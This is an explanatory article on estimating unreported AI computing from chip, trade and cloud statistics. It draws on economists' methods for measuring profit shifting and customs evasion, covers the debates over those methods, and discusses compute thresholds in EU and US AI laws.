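# Estimating unreported AI computing from chip, trade and cloud statistics

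## What is being inferred, and from which records

AI developers train and run their models on specialised chips, most of them in large data centres. Official statistics rarely show how many of these chips a country holds or who uses them. Estimating unreported AI computing means inferring this information from records that governments and companies keep for other reasons, such as customs declarations, statistics on trade in services, company accounts and chip sales. The approach comes from economists, who estimate missing profits, private wealth and smuggled goods by comparing one set of records with a total that someone else keeps. They treat the shortfall as a measure of what the first set leaves out.

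The quantity matters to regulators because several laws now base duties for AI models on how much computation went into training them. It also matters to anyone who wants governments to agree on limits to AI development, since each government would want a way to check that the others are complying. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) lists ten such methods, including the analysis of customs data.

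### One developer in four countries

A hypothetical developer has its headquarters and researchers in country A. Its subsidiary in country B signs the group's contracts and rents 10,000 chips from a data-centre company in country C. The customers who pay for the finished model live in country D.

Customs offices record goods that cross a border, including servers. Balance-of-payments statisticians record transactions between a country's residents and residents of other countries, so their figures depend on where the parties to a contract are resident, not on where the server is.

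| Country | What happens there | What its official statistics record |
|---|---|---|
| A (headquarters) | Researchers design the model and direct its training | Royalties and profits that arrive from the subsidiary in B |
| B (contracting subsidiary) | Staff sign the rental contract and bill the customers | Computer services bought from C and sold to D |
| C (rented chips) | The data-centre company imports servers and runs them | Imports of servers; computer services sold to B |
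| D (users) | Customers pay for access to the model | Computer services bought from B |

The servers appear in the goods statistics of C and of the country that shipped them. Country A, where the people who decide what to train work, may have no record of the chips. An analyst who searches C's service exports for customers from A will find none, because the recorded customer is in B. The service figures also combine AI chip rental with web hosting, software support and many other services. No statistical office in any of the four countries records the computation itself.

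### Four separate unknowns

For this developer, an outsider may not know where the chips are, who owns them, who uses them, or what they compute. It is easy to treat an answer to one of these questions as an answer to the next without noticing.

Customs data from C can show that servers arrived, but not who owns them, because the importer may be a distributor or an assembler. The owner's accounts, if published, show rental income but usually omit the tenants' names. Someone who obtained the rental contract could identify the tenant as a company in B and trace it to its parent in A. Even then, the 10,000 chips might be training a new model, running hundreds of small experiments or answering customers' questions. Conversely, a published model is evidence that a large amount of computing was done, but not of whose chips did it or in which country.

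Two terms help distinguish the first unknown from the third. The *host country* is where the chips physically run, whoever owns or uses them. *Remote access* is the use of chips in one country by a customer in another, usually by renting them, as Chinese firms do in Malaysian data centres.

Work on verifying international agreements makes similar distinctions. Wasil and colleagues treat an unauthorised data centre and an unauthorised training run as separate violations, and point out that inspectors who know about every data centre would still have to check what goes on inside. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) says a verifier must confirm that declared uses are what the developer claims, and must also rule out undeclared uses in both known and hidden data centres. Aggregate statistics mainly provide evidence about hidden data centres. They provide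 some evidence about undeclared use of known ones, and almost none about whether developers describe their declared uses honestly.

Published trade and cloud statistics are also weak evidence by the standards of the verification literature. Baker and colleagues propose six main layers of verification: security features in the chips, taps on data-centre networks, sensors that measure things like power draw, whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. They class satellite images and open-source information as less robust supplements, and the statistics would presumably belong in that category. However, the statistics already exist, and using them doesn't require anyone to grant access to a building.

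### Identities, residuals and mirror records

All the methods start from an *accounting identity*, an equation that is true by definition. For chips, the opening stock plus additions minus removals equals the closing stock. Suppose a country starts the year with 100,000 chips, imports 40,000, re-exports 5,000 and scraps 5,000. It must end the year with 130,000. If data-centre companies and other known owners report 110,000, then 20,000 are unaccounted for. The difference between the recorded total and the sum of the recorded parts is called the *residual*.

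The identity holds for the true quantities but may not hold for the recorded ones, and this causes most of the difficulty. The 20,000 chips could be in a hidden data centre, but they could also be in a warehouse or in universities that nobody surveyed, or they could have left the country in December on paperwork that customs processed in January. To read the residual as hidden computing, an analyst needs an *identifying assumption*, a condition that must hold before the residual can stand for the hidden quantity. Here the assumption would be that chips in warehouses, unsurveyed owners and late paperwork together account for almost none of the 20,000.

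Authors do not always state their assumptions. Wasil and colleagues write that a sudden surge in a region's imports of high-performance chips, far beyond the known needs of its declared facilities, would indicate non-compliance. This residual argument works only if stockpiling, onward shipment and ordinary commercial growth cannot explain the surge, which is a lot to assume in a quickly expanding market.

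A second method compares *mirror statistics*, the separate records that the exporting and importing countries keep of the same trade flow. If the exporting country records server shipments to C worth $1.2 billion and C records $900 million of arrivals from that country (again illustrative), the *mirror gap* is $300 million. Like the residual, the gap needs an identifying assumption, because two countries will date and value the same shipment differently even when both report honestly. Hidden projects smaller than these ordinary discrepancies will go unnoticed, so every method has a *detection limit*, the smallest hidden quantity that it would flag at stated rates of false alarm and missed detection.

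### Units of computation

The unit of work is the *FLOP*, or floating-point operation, which is one arithmetic operation on a computer. A common unit of capacity, the rate at which chips can do that work, is the *H100-equivalent* (H100e), the number of Nvidia H100s with the same total rated speed as a given collection of chips. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) use a peak of 989 trillion operations per second for the H100 and 300 trillion for the A100, an older Nvidia chip. On those figures, an A100 counts as about 0.3 H100e. The conversion makes sense only if both ratings are for the same numerical precision, because chips work faster on less precise numbers.

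The Commission calculates the total number of operations, C, as N × L × H × U, where N is the number of chips, L is the time in seconds, H is each chip's peak speed, and U is the average share of that peak the chips achieve. The Commission's worked examples assume a U of 50 percent. At that rate, an H100 performs about 4.3 × 10^19 operations a day, and 10^25 FLOP takes about 234,000 chip-days, or 2,600 H100s for 90 days. If the invented developer's 10,000 rented chips were all H100s and all worked on one model, they would pass 10^25 FLOP in a little over three weeks and 10^26 in just under eight months. Baker and colleagues define large-scale use as thousands of AI chips working for multiple months.

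A *training run* is the sustained computation that produces a model's parameters, the numbers that determine how it responds. It excludes earlier experiments and later service to users. The legal quantity is broader, at least in Europe. Under the European Commission's guidelines, a developer should count the main run, later fine-tuning, and the generation of any synthetic training data that is not publicly accessible. If it generates 100 samples and keeps ten, it should count the computation for all 100. It need not count safety evaluations, exploratory research whose only product is what the staff learned, or the training of a larger model from which it distils a smaller one. Two developers could therefore keep identical data centres equally busy for a year and end up on opposite sides of a legal threshold, and counting their chips would not distinguish them.

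### The legal thresholds and where they reach

Of the four relevant laws, those in the European Union and California already apply, and those in New York and Illinois take effect on January 1, 2027.

Article 51 of the EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has "high impact capabilities", and so poses systemic risk, when its cumulative training computation exceeds 10^25 FLOP. The threshold is unchanged in the consolidated text of July 27, 2026 (European Commission, *Article 51*). The Commission can amend it, but Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, reported in April that the Commission had not committed to doing so, although experts and EU governments had urged an update and tens of models were about to exceed the threshold.

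The European test does not depend on where a model is trained. According to the Commission's guidelines, the duties fall on whoever places a model on the Union market, wherever that provider is established. If country D in the example is a member state, the duties apply to a provider that sells the model there, even though the chips are in C. The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the threshold or of learning that it will meet it. Because developers allocate computing in advance, under the guidelines they should estimate the total before the main run begins. The estimate need only be accurate to within 30 percent, so even a fully compliant declaration is a fairly imprecise figure to compare with other estimates.

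The American thresholds are ten times higher. California's Senate Bill 53, as reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), covers models trained with more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations, including later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. It sets no condition on where the training happens. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* has the same threshold but applies only to models "developed, deployed, or operating in whole or in part" in the state. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* notes that California has no such clause, and suggests that the clause could help New York's law survive a challenge under the constitutional doctrine that limits a state's power over business elsewhere. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*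 also starts at 10^26, but it uses similar territorial wording only where it requires large developers to file a disclosure statement before they develop, deploy or operate a covered model wholly or partly in Illinois.

So training in New York or Illinois can bring a developer under those states' laws, but developers that train elsewhere are not exempt. The law firm Crowell & Moring, in *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*, interprets all three state laws as covering any developer whose models are accessible to users in the state. It says that only a handful of models now exceed 10^26 FLOP, and that analysts project about 30 by 2027 and over 200 by 2030. In all three states, the heavier duties apply only to developers that, with their affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous year.

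The statistics on chips are organised by host country, but none of the four laws makes the host country decisive. A good estimate for country C could therefore reveal a lot of unexplained computing there without being evidence that anyone had broken a law. California's legislators did see the problem of checking from outside, and they require the state's Department of Technology, when it recommends changes to the definitions, to consider whether parties "other than the frontier developer" could verify who is covered.

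### Who is hiding what from whom

There are three degrees of missing computing. Computing is *unobserved* if it is absent from the analyst's data, even if a tax office has it on file. It is *unreported* if nobody has declared it to an authority that might want to know about it. It is *concealed* if somebody has deliberately kept it out of the records.

Suppose the developer spends 5 × 10^25 FLOP in country C on a model that it never offers in the European Union. The run is too small for the American laws and outside the European one, so the developer can leave it unreported without breaking any of the four. If the developer sells the model in the Union without notifying the Commission, it is in breach, but the servers, the rental contract and the electricity bills still appear in ordinary records. If it rents the servers through a shell company under a false description, it is concealing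 the run.

How much can be concealed depends on who is concealing it. A company controls few records besides its own. The server manufacturer books the sale, the exporting country's customs office records the shipment, and the data-centre company declares its income, and each has its own reasons to file correctly. To hide a large run from a government, the company needs false papers or accomplices at several of these organisations, and a false entry in one set of records tends to create a discrepancy in another. The economists' methods are most likely to work in this situation.

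A state that hides its own project also runs the customs and statistical offices, so it can withhold a figure, merge it into a broader category or change it. If it changes both sides of an identity consistently, a residual calculated entirely from its own data will be zero, however large the project. That leaves the records of other countries, which also become sparser if the state makes its own chips. Wasil and colleagues list local manufacture and the use of older chips as ways to evade customs analysis.

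The state laws in New York and Illinois do not cover government projects, since both define a "person" as an individual, company or other nongovernmental body. The European Act does not apply to AI systems placed on the market for military, defence or national security purposes, according to Bird & Bird's *European Union Artificial Intelligence Act Guide*. A government project may therefore have no declaration to compare an estimate with, unless an international agreement requires one. Baker and colleagues have such agreements in mind, and they count a method as internationally effective only if it works against states determined to conceal a violation.

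Many real cases will fall between the two. A host government may keep accurate records in C but have no interest in sharing them, for instance because the tenant pays well and is evading some other country's rules. The government that wants the information would still have to work from its own records.

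## How economists estimate profits shifted between countries

Governments that tax multinational companies also depend on records kept in countries with little reason to help them. A multinational can report much of its profit in a *tax haven*, a country that taxes it lightly, even when most of its staff and customers are elsewhere. For example, a German subsidiary can overpay a sister company in a haven for services, borrow from it at a high interest rate, or pay it royalties for a trademark that the group has moved there. Economists call this profit shifting. Little of it is concealed, since companies report these profits to the haven's authorities, but no government's records show how much profit each country would have recorded without the tax incentive.

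*The Missing Profits of Nations* (Tørsløv, Wier and Zucman, 2022) used official statistics for 2015 to estimate how much profit was shifted between countries worldwide. Many earlier researchers had used company accounts, which leave large gaps. Orbis, a commercial database, compiles figures from public business registries, but Bermuda has no such registry and the American ones contain no income figures. Tørsløv and colleagues could trace only 17 percent of multinationals' 2012 profits to particular subsidiaries in Orbis. For Apple in 2016, Orbis had the correct worldwide profit of €55.3 billion, but subsidiaries with recorded profits accounted for only €2.0 billion of it.

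### Profits per dollar of wages

The three economists instead used *foreign affiliates statistics*. To compile them, a national statistical office surveys the companies in its country that foreigners control, usually by owning more than half of the shares. It publishes the companies' total wages and profits but keeps individual answers confidential. Most developed countries, including the major tax havens, have published such figures since about 2010.

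From these totals, Tørsløv and colleagues calculate a profit-to-wage ratio, pre-tax profits (after depreciation and net interest) divided by the full cost of employing staff. They chose it because shifting moves profits between countries but not wages. A haven subsidiary that receives royalties from the rest of its group will report a lot of profit for very few employees.

The statistics cover only foreign-controlled companies. To get the ratio for local companies, the economists take the wages and profits of all companies from the national accounts and subtract those of foreign-controlled companies. The table shows this calculation for an invented haven, in billions of dollars.

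| Companies in the invented haven | Wages | Pre-tax profits | Profit-to-wage ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| All companies (national accounts) | 10.0 | 12.2 | 122% |
| Foreign-controlled (affiliates statistics) | 2.0 | 9.0 | 450% |
| Local (residual) | 8.0 | 3.2 | 40% |

The next step requires a benchmark, the ratio that the foreign-controlled companies would have if nobody shifted profits. The baseline estimate uses the ratio of local companies in the same haven. Then:

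**Shifted profits = (foreign ratio − benchmark ratio) × foreign firms' wage bill**

For the invented haven, the estimated shifted profit is (4.5 − 0.4) × $2 billion, or $8.2 billion. The remaining $0.8 billion is the profit that the foreign companies would normally earn with a wage bill of $2 billion.

The formula simplifies to the foreign companies' recorded profits minus the benchmark ratio times their wages. If the statistical office misses $1 billion of these companies' profits, the estimate is $1 billion too low, whereas missing $1 billion of their wages makes it only $0.4 billion too high, because the benchmark ratio is 0.4. An analyst could use the same arithmetic for rented computing, but would need a different benchmark and would face different errors.

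In tax havens, foreign-controlled companies report much more profit per dollar of wages than local companies do. In Ireland in 2015, foreign-controlled companies reported $8 of profit for each dollar of wages, compared with 68 cents for local companies. The foreign-controlled companies paid 24 percent of Irish wages and booked 78 percent of the profits. In Puerto Rico, they reported $16.25 of profit per dollar of wages. Across all the havens, the figures were $2.77 for foreign-controlled companies and 34 cents for local ones.

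In high-tax countries, multinationals are slightly less profitable than local companies, which would not be the case if they were simply better businesses. In the United Kingdom, for example, the profitability ratio was 26 percent for foreign-controlled companies and 48 percent for local ones. Local companies in havens are about as profitable as local companies elsewhere, so havens do not seem to be unusually good places to do business in general.

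### The global estimate

Tørsløv and colleagues count 41 countries and territories as havens. Five of them (Belgium, Ireland, Luxembourg, the Netherlands and Switzerland) belong to the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. The other 36 include Singapore, Hong Kong, Bermuda and the Cayman Islands. They estimate that companies shifted $616 billion in profits to the 41 havens in 2015, including $106 billion to Ireland, the largest destination.

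The shifted profits are 36 percent of what the paper calls multinational profits, the $1.7 trillion that companies made outside their parent's country. That total includes Apple's profits in Germany and Ireland but not in the United States. The shifted amount is only about 5 percent of all corporate profits worldwide, which were $11.5 trillion. The choice of denominator caused some confusion when Tørsløv and colleagues released a working paper in 2018 with a figure of "close to 40%". In *Reading the Missing Profits of Nations*, Forstater (2018) praised the data work but warned that readers could mistake such a headline for a measure of potential revenue gains.

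Another check uses a longer series on the foreign subsidiaries of American companies. In the 1960s and 1970s, subsidiaries in havens were about as profitable as those elsewhere. By 2015, the ratios were 346 percent in havens and 46 percent elsewhere. Differences in industry, capital and research spending explain little of this gap, and in 2014 only 8 percent of the subsidiaries' research staff worked in havens. The statistical uncertainty is large in some years because the published tables separate just seven havens or groups of havens. Even so, the change over time is hard to explain without tax.

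### Tracing profits back to their source

The formula shows how much profit arrived in a haven but not which countries lost it. To allocate the losses, Tørsløv and colleagues use *bilateral* balance-of-payments data, which break down a country's transactions by partner country. They select two kinds of payments that earlier research linked to profit shifting, interest within a corporate group and purchases of certain services. The services are the use of intellectual property, headquarters services such as management and advertising, finance and insurance, and information and communication technology.

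Some of this trade would exist without any tax motive, so the economists use the average ratio of service exports to national income in EU countries that are not havens as the normal level. They count anything above that level as excess, and they treat interest in a similar way. They then assign each partner country a share of the haven's shifted profits equal to its share of the excess payments.

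Suppose these service exports equal 30 percent of the invented haven's national income, against a normal 3 percent. The method then counts 90 percent of the exports to each partner as excess. If the haven sold $6 billion of services to country P and $3 billion to country Q, the excess is $5.4 billion for P and $2.7 billion for Q. If excess interest from Q adds $0.9 billion, Q's total rises to $3.6 billion. P then accounts for 60 percent of the $9 billion combined excess, so the method assigns P $4.9 billion of the $8.2 billion in shifted profits and Q the remaining $3.3 billion.

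The $9 billion of excess payments is also a second estimate of the haven's shifted profits, one that doesn't use wages. Worldwide, this alternative method gives $646 billion, close to the baseline of $616 billion. Tørsløv and colleagues say that the two estimates also match haven by haven. They do for Bermuda ($24 billion and $22 billion) and Puerto Rico ($42 billion and $44 billion), but the alternative is much higher than the baseline for Luxembourg ($88 billion against $47 billion) and Belgium ($34 billion against $13 billion). The global total therefore looks more reliable than the estimates for some individual havens.

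In the baseline estimates, companies shifted $143 billion out of the United States and $216 billion out of the European Union in 2015. Without the shifting, recorded corporate profits would have been 17 percent higher in France, 14 percent higher in the United Kingdom and 8 percent higher in the United States. If economists instead assign the shifted profits to the countries where the parent companies are based, the ranking changes, and American parents account for about half of the total.

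There is no single correct way to assign shifted profits to countries. Tørsløv and colleagues give the example of an American company whose French subsidiary sells digital services and pays royalties to a Bermuda affiliate. Their method assigns some of the Bermuda profit to France, where the customers are. Other economists divide profits according to wages and capital, and would assign all of the Bermuda profit to the United States if the employees and equipment were there. Tørsløv and colleagues consider both approaches relevant. Estimating computing rented across borders also requires choosing which country to assign it to.

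Payments may also pass through several havens. About 77 percent of the profits that leave high-tax EU countries go first to havens inside the EU, but 46 percent end up in havens outside it. Luxembourg received $88 billion in such payments and kept $47 billion. An analyst who looked only at the first payment would overstate Luxembourg's role and understate that of havens outside the EU, such as Bermuda.

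### The assumptions behind the estimate

Treating the excess profits of foreign-controlled companies as shifted profits requires several assumptions. One is that companies record wages where the work is done. If people working in Bermuda were on a London office's payroll, Bermuda's wage bill would understate the activity there, and some genuine profit would look shifted. The formula shows that this error has a modest effect when the benchmark ratio is low. The wage data are weakest for the smaller havens, many of which publish no affiliates statistics. For these, the economists estimate wages from the profit-to-wage ratios of American subsidiaries there.

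The local companies must also be a fair benchmark. Foreign-controlled companies may use more machinery per worker, but this does not affect the ratio if the *elasticity of substitution* between capital and labour is exactly 1, as the baseline assumes. This elasticity measures how readily firms replace one with the other as their relative costs change. The baseline also assumes that foreign and local companies in a haven face the same degree of competition, and that local companies are not themselves bringing in shifted profits. The last assumption is doubtful in places like Hong Kong, because a haven's own multinationals count as local.

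Tørsløv and colleagues tested these conditions by changing one at a time and then several together.

| Change to the baseline | Shifted profits worldwide in 2015 |
|---|---|
| None | $616 billion |
| Benchmark ratio 45 percentage points higher | $506 billion |
| Elasticity of substitution of 1.3 | $586 billion |
| Elasticity of substitution of 0.7 | $663 billion |
| Multinationals based in havens also shift profits in | $693 billion |
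| No corrections to the havens' own data | $507 billion |
| All the changes that lower the estimate | $369 billion |
| All the changes that raise it | $740 billion |

The last two rows correspond to 22 percent and 43 percent of multinational profits. These figures result from different assumptions and are not the bounds of a statistical confidence interval.

The 45-point increase comes from research on how foreign ownership, size and productivity affect a company's profitability, and it roughly doubles the benchmark. It reduces the Irish estimate only from $106 billion to $100 billion, because Ireland's foreign ratio of 800 percent is far above any plausible benchmark. The Dutch estimate falls from $57 billion to $22 billion, and the Belgian one from $13 billion to zero. The estimates are therefore more sensitive to the choice of benchmark when the foreign ratio is closer to it. Any adaptation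 of the method to computing would have the same weakness, especially if the hidden activity were small.

The estimate also depends on havens recording the profits that companies book there, and some do not. The Cayman Islands, for instance, leave their offshore sector out of their balance of payments. Tørsløv and colleagues compare each haven's figures with what partner countries report for the same transactions, and raise the haven's figures where the partners report more. Without these corrections, the global estimate falls by 18 percent. Economists also use this comparison, known as mirror statistics, to estimate missing wealth and missing imports.

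Finally, the allocation to source countries assumes that profits moved along the same routes as bilateral payments. For these payments, the economists rely more on the figures havens report than on those of their trading partners. Six EU havens report service exports to other EU countries that are more than 30 percent higher than the imports those countries record. This is probably because a Luxembourg company, for example, can sell music subscriptions directly to French households, so no French company records the purchase. Sales of computing services to customers abroad could create the same kind of gap. Profit shifting can also inflate recorded trade in computing services, because information and communication technology is one of the service categories companies use to shift profits.

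### The dispute over double counting

While *The Missing Profits of Nations* was still a working paper, the accounting scholars Blouin and Robinson (2019) argued in *Double counting accounting* that much of the research on profit shifting had counted the same profits more than once. They examined surveys by the US Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA), which collects data on American companies' foreign subsidiaries. When one foreign subsidiary owns another, the BEA requires the owner to include its share of the other's profit, called *equity income*, in its own net income, whether or not it receives any money.

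In one example, an American parent owns a Dutch company, which owns a German one. The German company earns and reports $280. The Dutch company earns $45 from its own activities but reports $325, because it includes the German company's $280. Together they report $605, although they earned only $325. Companies often put their holding companies in tax havens, so the double-counted income tends to appear there. Income from owned companies, called equity income, made up $681 billion of the $1,016 billion in foreign net income that the BEA recorded in 2016.

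The BEA also publishes *direct investment income*, which counts each dollar once but assigns it to the company that the American parent owns directly. In the example, the total of $325 would be correct, but all of it would wrongly appear in the Netherlands and none in Germany.

Blouin and Robinson recommend subtracting equity income from net income. When they did this with the data behind a prominent estimate by the economist Kimberly Clausing, the estimated share of American corporate tax revenue lost to profit shifting fell from 30–45 percent to 4–15 percent. They also reduced Zucman's figure for the share of American companies' foreign profits in six havens in 2013 from 55 percent to 35 percent.

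Tørsløv and colleagues agree that the measure should exclude equity income, but reply convincingly that they never used the series that includes it. They use a different BEA series, *profit-type return*, which excludes it. The choice of series matters greatly for a territory with many holding companies. In Bermuda in 2015, net income was $72.1 billion, while profit-type return was $7.1 billion. They also show that Blouin and Robinson's corrected series for the haven share nearly matches one that Wright and Zucman had already published using profit-type return.

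Blouin and Robinson also objected to the corrections to the havens' data. In 2015, countries together reported receiving about $200 billion more in direct investment income from abroad than they reported paying. The two totals should be equal, and Tørsløv and colleagues concluded that havens were failing to record profits. Blouin and Robinson thought that the American figures were too high. If the United States counts both the German $280 and the Dutch company's own $45 as income from the Netherlands, while the Netherlands counts only the $45, the two countries' figures differ by $280 although no profit is missing. Of a $103 billion gap for European havens, $95 billion involved the United States, and Blouin and Robinson took this as a sign that American accounting was responsible.

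The two sides disagree about what international rules require. Blouin and Robinson write that the guidelines do not specify how to account for the profits of indirectly owned companies. Tørsløv and colleagues quote an OECD standard that requires every country to assign the earnings of the whole ownership chain to the directly owned company. Under that standard, the Netherlands should also report $325, and there should be no gap. They add that a comparable gap appears between the American and European affiliates statistics, which exclude equity income, so equity income cannot explain the whole gap.

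Tørsløv and colleagues also compared direct investment income country by country. Canada reported paying $17.9 billion to the United States in 2015, and the United States reported receiving $18.5 billion. Ireland reported paying $0.8 billion, and the United States reported receiving $52 billion. They infer that the American data are sound and the Irish data incomplete. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because Blouin and Robinson's explanation also predicts the largest gaps where holding companies cluster. The OECD standard doesn't resolve this, since haven statisticians may not follow it. Even if Blouin and Robinson were entirely right, the global estimate would fall only to about $507 billion, the figure obtained by leaving the haven data uncorrected.

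Tørsløv and colleagues report that the section on their work was no longer in Blouin and Robinson's paper by May 2020. Blouin and Robinson kept their broader argument, and their abstract from that month still describes influential estimates as overstated. The latest version, dated October 2023 and retitled *Accounting for the Profits of Multinational Enterprises*, explains how to avoid double counting and misplaced income, and illustrates these errors in several data sources.

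Estimates for American companies also still differed. For 2016, Tørsløv and colleagues put the share of these companies' foreign profits in tax havens at 54 percent, while Blouin and Robinson's preferred measure gives 42 percent. About half of the difference is Puerto Rico, which the BEA surveys do not treat as foreign. Garcia-Bernardo, Janský and Zucman (2022), in *Did the Tax Cuts and Jobs Act Reduce Profit Shifting*, reconciled surveys, company accounts and tax data, and found a share of around 50 percent throughout 2015–2020. Zucman also co-wrote the Tørsløv paper, so this is not an independent check, but the agreement between separately collected data sources is useful evidence.

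### What country-by-country reports added

The tax data in that comparison came from *country-by-country reports*, which the OECD introduced as part of an international effort against profit shifting. Each report lists a large multinational's revenue, profits, taxes, employees and tangible assets in each jurisdiction. The United States requires them from companies with annual revenue above $850 million. Filing was voluntary for 2016 and compulsory from 2017. Tax authorities publish the totals by country, usually without naming the companies.

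Country-by-country reports cover many places that other sources combine or omit. The published American totals include 25 African countries, while the BEA survey data that researchers often use include three. The reports also place profits where a company is liable for tax, which can differ from where it is registered. Google Holdings, which held intellectual property for its group, was registered in Ireland but taxable in Bermuda. It made $13.7 billion in operating income in 2019, which the BEA series probably placed in Ireland. Garcia-Bernardo and colleagues find more profit in Bermuda and less in Ireland in the country-by-country data than in the BEA series.

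However, the new reports introduced their own double-counting problem. Until 2020, the OECD's instructions did not clearly tell companies to exclude dividends from their own subsidiaries, so a profit that passed through three holding companies could appear several times. Equity income is different, because an owner records it even when it receives no dividend, but it has a similar effect on the totals. Garcia-Bernardo and colleagues corrected for the double counting by using company accounts to calculate what the reports should add up to, then scaling the data to match.

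In 2019, the OECD clarified the rule on dividends for reporting periods from January 2020. In *The 500 billion dollar decision for the world* (2026), Tax Justice Network corrects the 2016–2019 figures for dividends counted more than once and expects the problem to be much smaller in later years. Without a correction, an analyst comparing years before and after the change could mistake the effect of new reporting instructions for a change in companies' behaviour.

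Some researchers have had access to individual companies' reports. *Global Profit Shifting of Multinational Companies* (2022) uses reports from more than 3,600 large multinationals. These companies reported 7 percent of their profits in jurisdictions with effective tax rates below 5 percent, where they had 3 percent of their tangible assets and 0.4 percent of their employees. An EU directive now also requires public country-by-country disclosure. Romania was the first to apply it, from the 2023 financial year. In July 2026, the EU Tax Observatory, a research institute, published a report on how complete the new disclosures are and how much of multinationals' activity they reveal.

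Global estimates still differ despite better data. *Global Profit Shifting, 1975-2019* (Wier and Zucman, 2022) extended the earlier series and found that the share of multinational profits in havens held steady during 2015–2019, despite the international effort to reduce it. According to UNU-WIDER's *New global estimates on profits in tax havens*, the shifted share rose from under 2 percent in the 1970s to 37 percent in 2019, when it cost governments roughly €250 billion in tax. Agence Europe's *EU Tax Observatory deplores increase in transfer of profits by multinational companies* gives the observatory's figure of $1 trillion in shifted profits for 2022. The study of 3,600 companies puts their tax saving at only €53 billion. The two tax figures are not strictly comparable because this study covers a limited set of firms and uses a different method, but a nearly fivefold difference is large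 for a quantity that companies report to tax authorities every year.

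## How two-sided records reveal missing goods and wealth

Tørsløv and colleagues could correct the tax havens' figures because a payment between two countries should appear in the records of both. Trade economists also compare two countries' records to look for tax evasion, since a trader with a reason to lie to one country's customs office often has no reason to lie to the other's.

Fisman and Wei (2004), in *Tax Rates and Tax Evasion*, compared the goods that Hong Kong reported exporting to mainland China in 1998 with the goods that China reported importing from Hong Kong. Importers in China owed a tariff and value-added tax (VAT), which together averaged 36 percent across the products in the study. They could save money by declaring less than they had bought. The two economists treated Hong Kong's figure as the true one, and for each product they calculated:

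**Gap = log(exports reported by Hong Kong) − log(imports reported by China)**

Because the gap is a difference in logarithms, it measures the proportional difference between the two records. A gap of zero means the records agree, and a gap of 0.1 means Hong Kong's figure is about 10 percent higher. The main sample contains 1,663 products, each a six-digit category in the Harmonized System, the classification shared by customs offices around the world.

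The average gap was −0.12, so China typically recorded slightly more than Hong Kong had sent. Evasion alone would have made the average gap positive. Importers do not usually declare more taxable goods than they receive, so something else was also distorting the comparison.

### Why honest records disagree

Export and import records of the same trade can differ because customs offices generally value exports as they leave the country, but include the cost of transport and insurance in the value of imports. The adjustment for this came to 0.8 percent of GDP in France in 2024 (Lavenant and Pluyaud, 2026, *How big is China's trade surplus?*). The records can also differ because goods that leave in December may arrive in January.

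Re-exports, goods that pass through one place on the way to another, cause larger problems. When American goods reach China through Hong Kong, Hong Kong records an export to China, while China is supposed to record an import from the United States. Chinese customs officers could not always tell where goods had come from. For example, Taiwan did not allow its companies to trade directly with the mainland, so the companies often named Hong Kong as the destination, and the shipping labels were changed on the way. China could then record Taiwanese goods as imports from Hong Kong.

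Confidentiality can produce a gap even when both customs offices have perfect records. If only one company in a country imports a product, the statistical office may withhold the figure or move it into a broader category to avoid revealing that company's trade. The exporting country's published figure then has no matching import figure.

The table applies some of these corrections to the Hong Kong data. The first two rows use totals that Fisman and Wei report, rescaled so that Hong Kong's direct exports equal 100. The 5 percent for freight and the 2 percent for misattributed re-exports are invented.

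| Comparison | Hong Kong's figure | China's figure | Apparently missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| All goods sent from Hong Kong to China | 647 | 86 | 87% |
| Without re-exports | 100 | 86 | 14% |
| Also without freight and insurance (5%) | 100 | 82 | 18% |
| Also without re-exports that China counted as Hong Kong goods (2% of re-exports) | 100 | 71 | 29% |

An analyst who forgot about re-exports would conclude that most of the trade had vanished. Hong Kong's re-exports were more than five times its direct exports, so even a small error in assigning them greatly changes the result. The later corrections are each small and plausible, but together they raise the estimate from 14 to 29 percent.

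### Gaps that follow the tax rate

Fisman and Wei did not try to correct for every honest cause. Instead, they tested whether the gap was larger for products with higher taxes, using this equation:

**Gap = α + β × tax rate + error**

Here α is a constant and β measures how much the gap grows as the tax rises. If Chinese customs mistakes some re-exports for Hong Kong goods, the same tax applies, so importers gain nothing from the mistake. It should therefore be about as common for heavily taxed products as for lightly taxed ones, which means it lowers α but leaves β unchanged. The identifying assumption is only that honest discrepancies are unrelated to the tax rate, which is much easier to believe than that they are small.

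The estimate of β was 2.93, with a standard error of 0.74, so each additional percentage point of tax was associated with a gap about 3 percent larger. The ratio of Hong Kong's figure to China's would be about a third higher for a product taxed at 40 percent than for one taxed at 30 percent. This was clear evidence of evasion, even though the average gap had the wrong sign.

The records for individual products were extremely noisy. A gap of one standard deviation means that one country's figure is more than seven times the other's, and tax rates explained only 2 percent of the variation in the gap. The pattern across 1,663 products is good evidence of evasion, but the gap for any one product is almost worthless. Also, β does not measure total evasion, because α combines honest errors with any evasion that is equally common at all tax rates.

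Importers can also evade tax by declaring a product as something similar with a lower rate. In 1998, China's tariff was 26.7 percent on numerically controlled milling machines and 35 or 37 percent on other milling machines, so an importer could save money by declaring an ordinary machine as a numerically controlled one. To test for this, Fisman and Wei added to their regression the average tax on the other products in the same four-digit category. If importers relabel goods, a product's gap should be larger when those other products have lower taxes, so the coefficient on the average tax should be negative.

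| Gap measured in | Coefficient on the product's own tax | Coefficient on the tax on similar products |
|---|---|---|
| Value | 2.93 | not included |
| Value | 6.07 | −3.16 |
| Quantity | 1.13 (not significant) | not included |
| Quantity | 8.37 | −7.93 |

The coefficients on the tax on similar products are negative, as expected if importers relabelled goods. If the tax on a product and on all similar products rises by one point, the two effects on the quantity gap nearly cancel (8.37 − 7.93 = 0.44). This suggests that importers moved units from one category to another but left few out altogether. For the value gap, the sum is still 2.91, so importers probably also understated prices.

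For example, China's 1996 tax rates within a four-digit furniture category differed by 20 percentage points on average, and the gap was 64 percent higher for the products with the highest rates than for those with the lowest. After China introduced uniform furniture rates in 1997, the difference in the gap shrank to about 3 percent.

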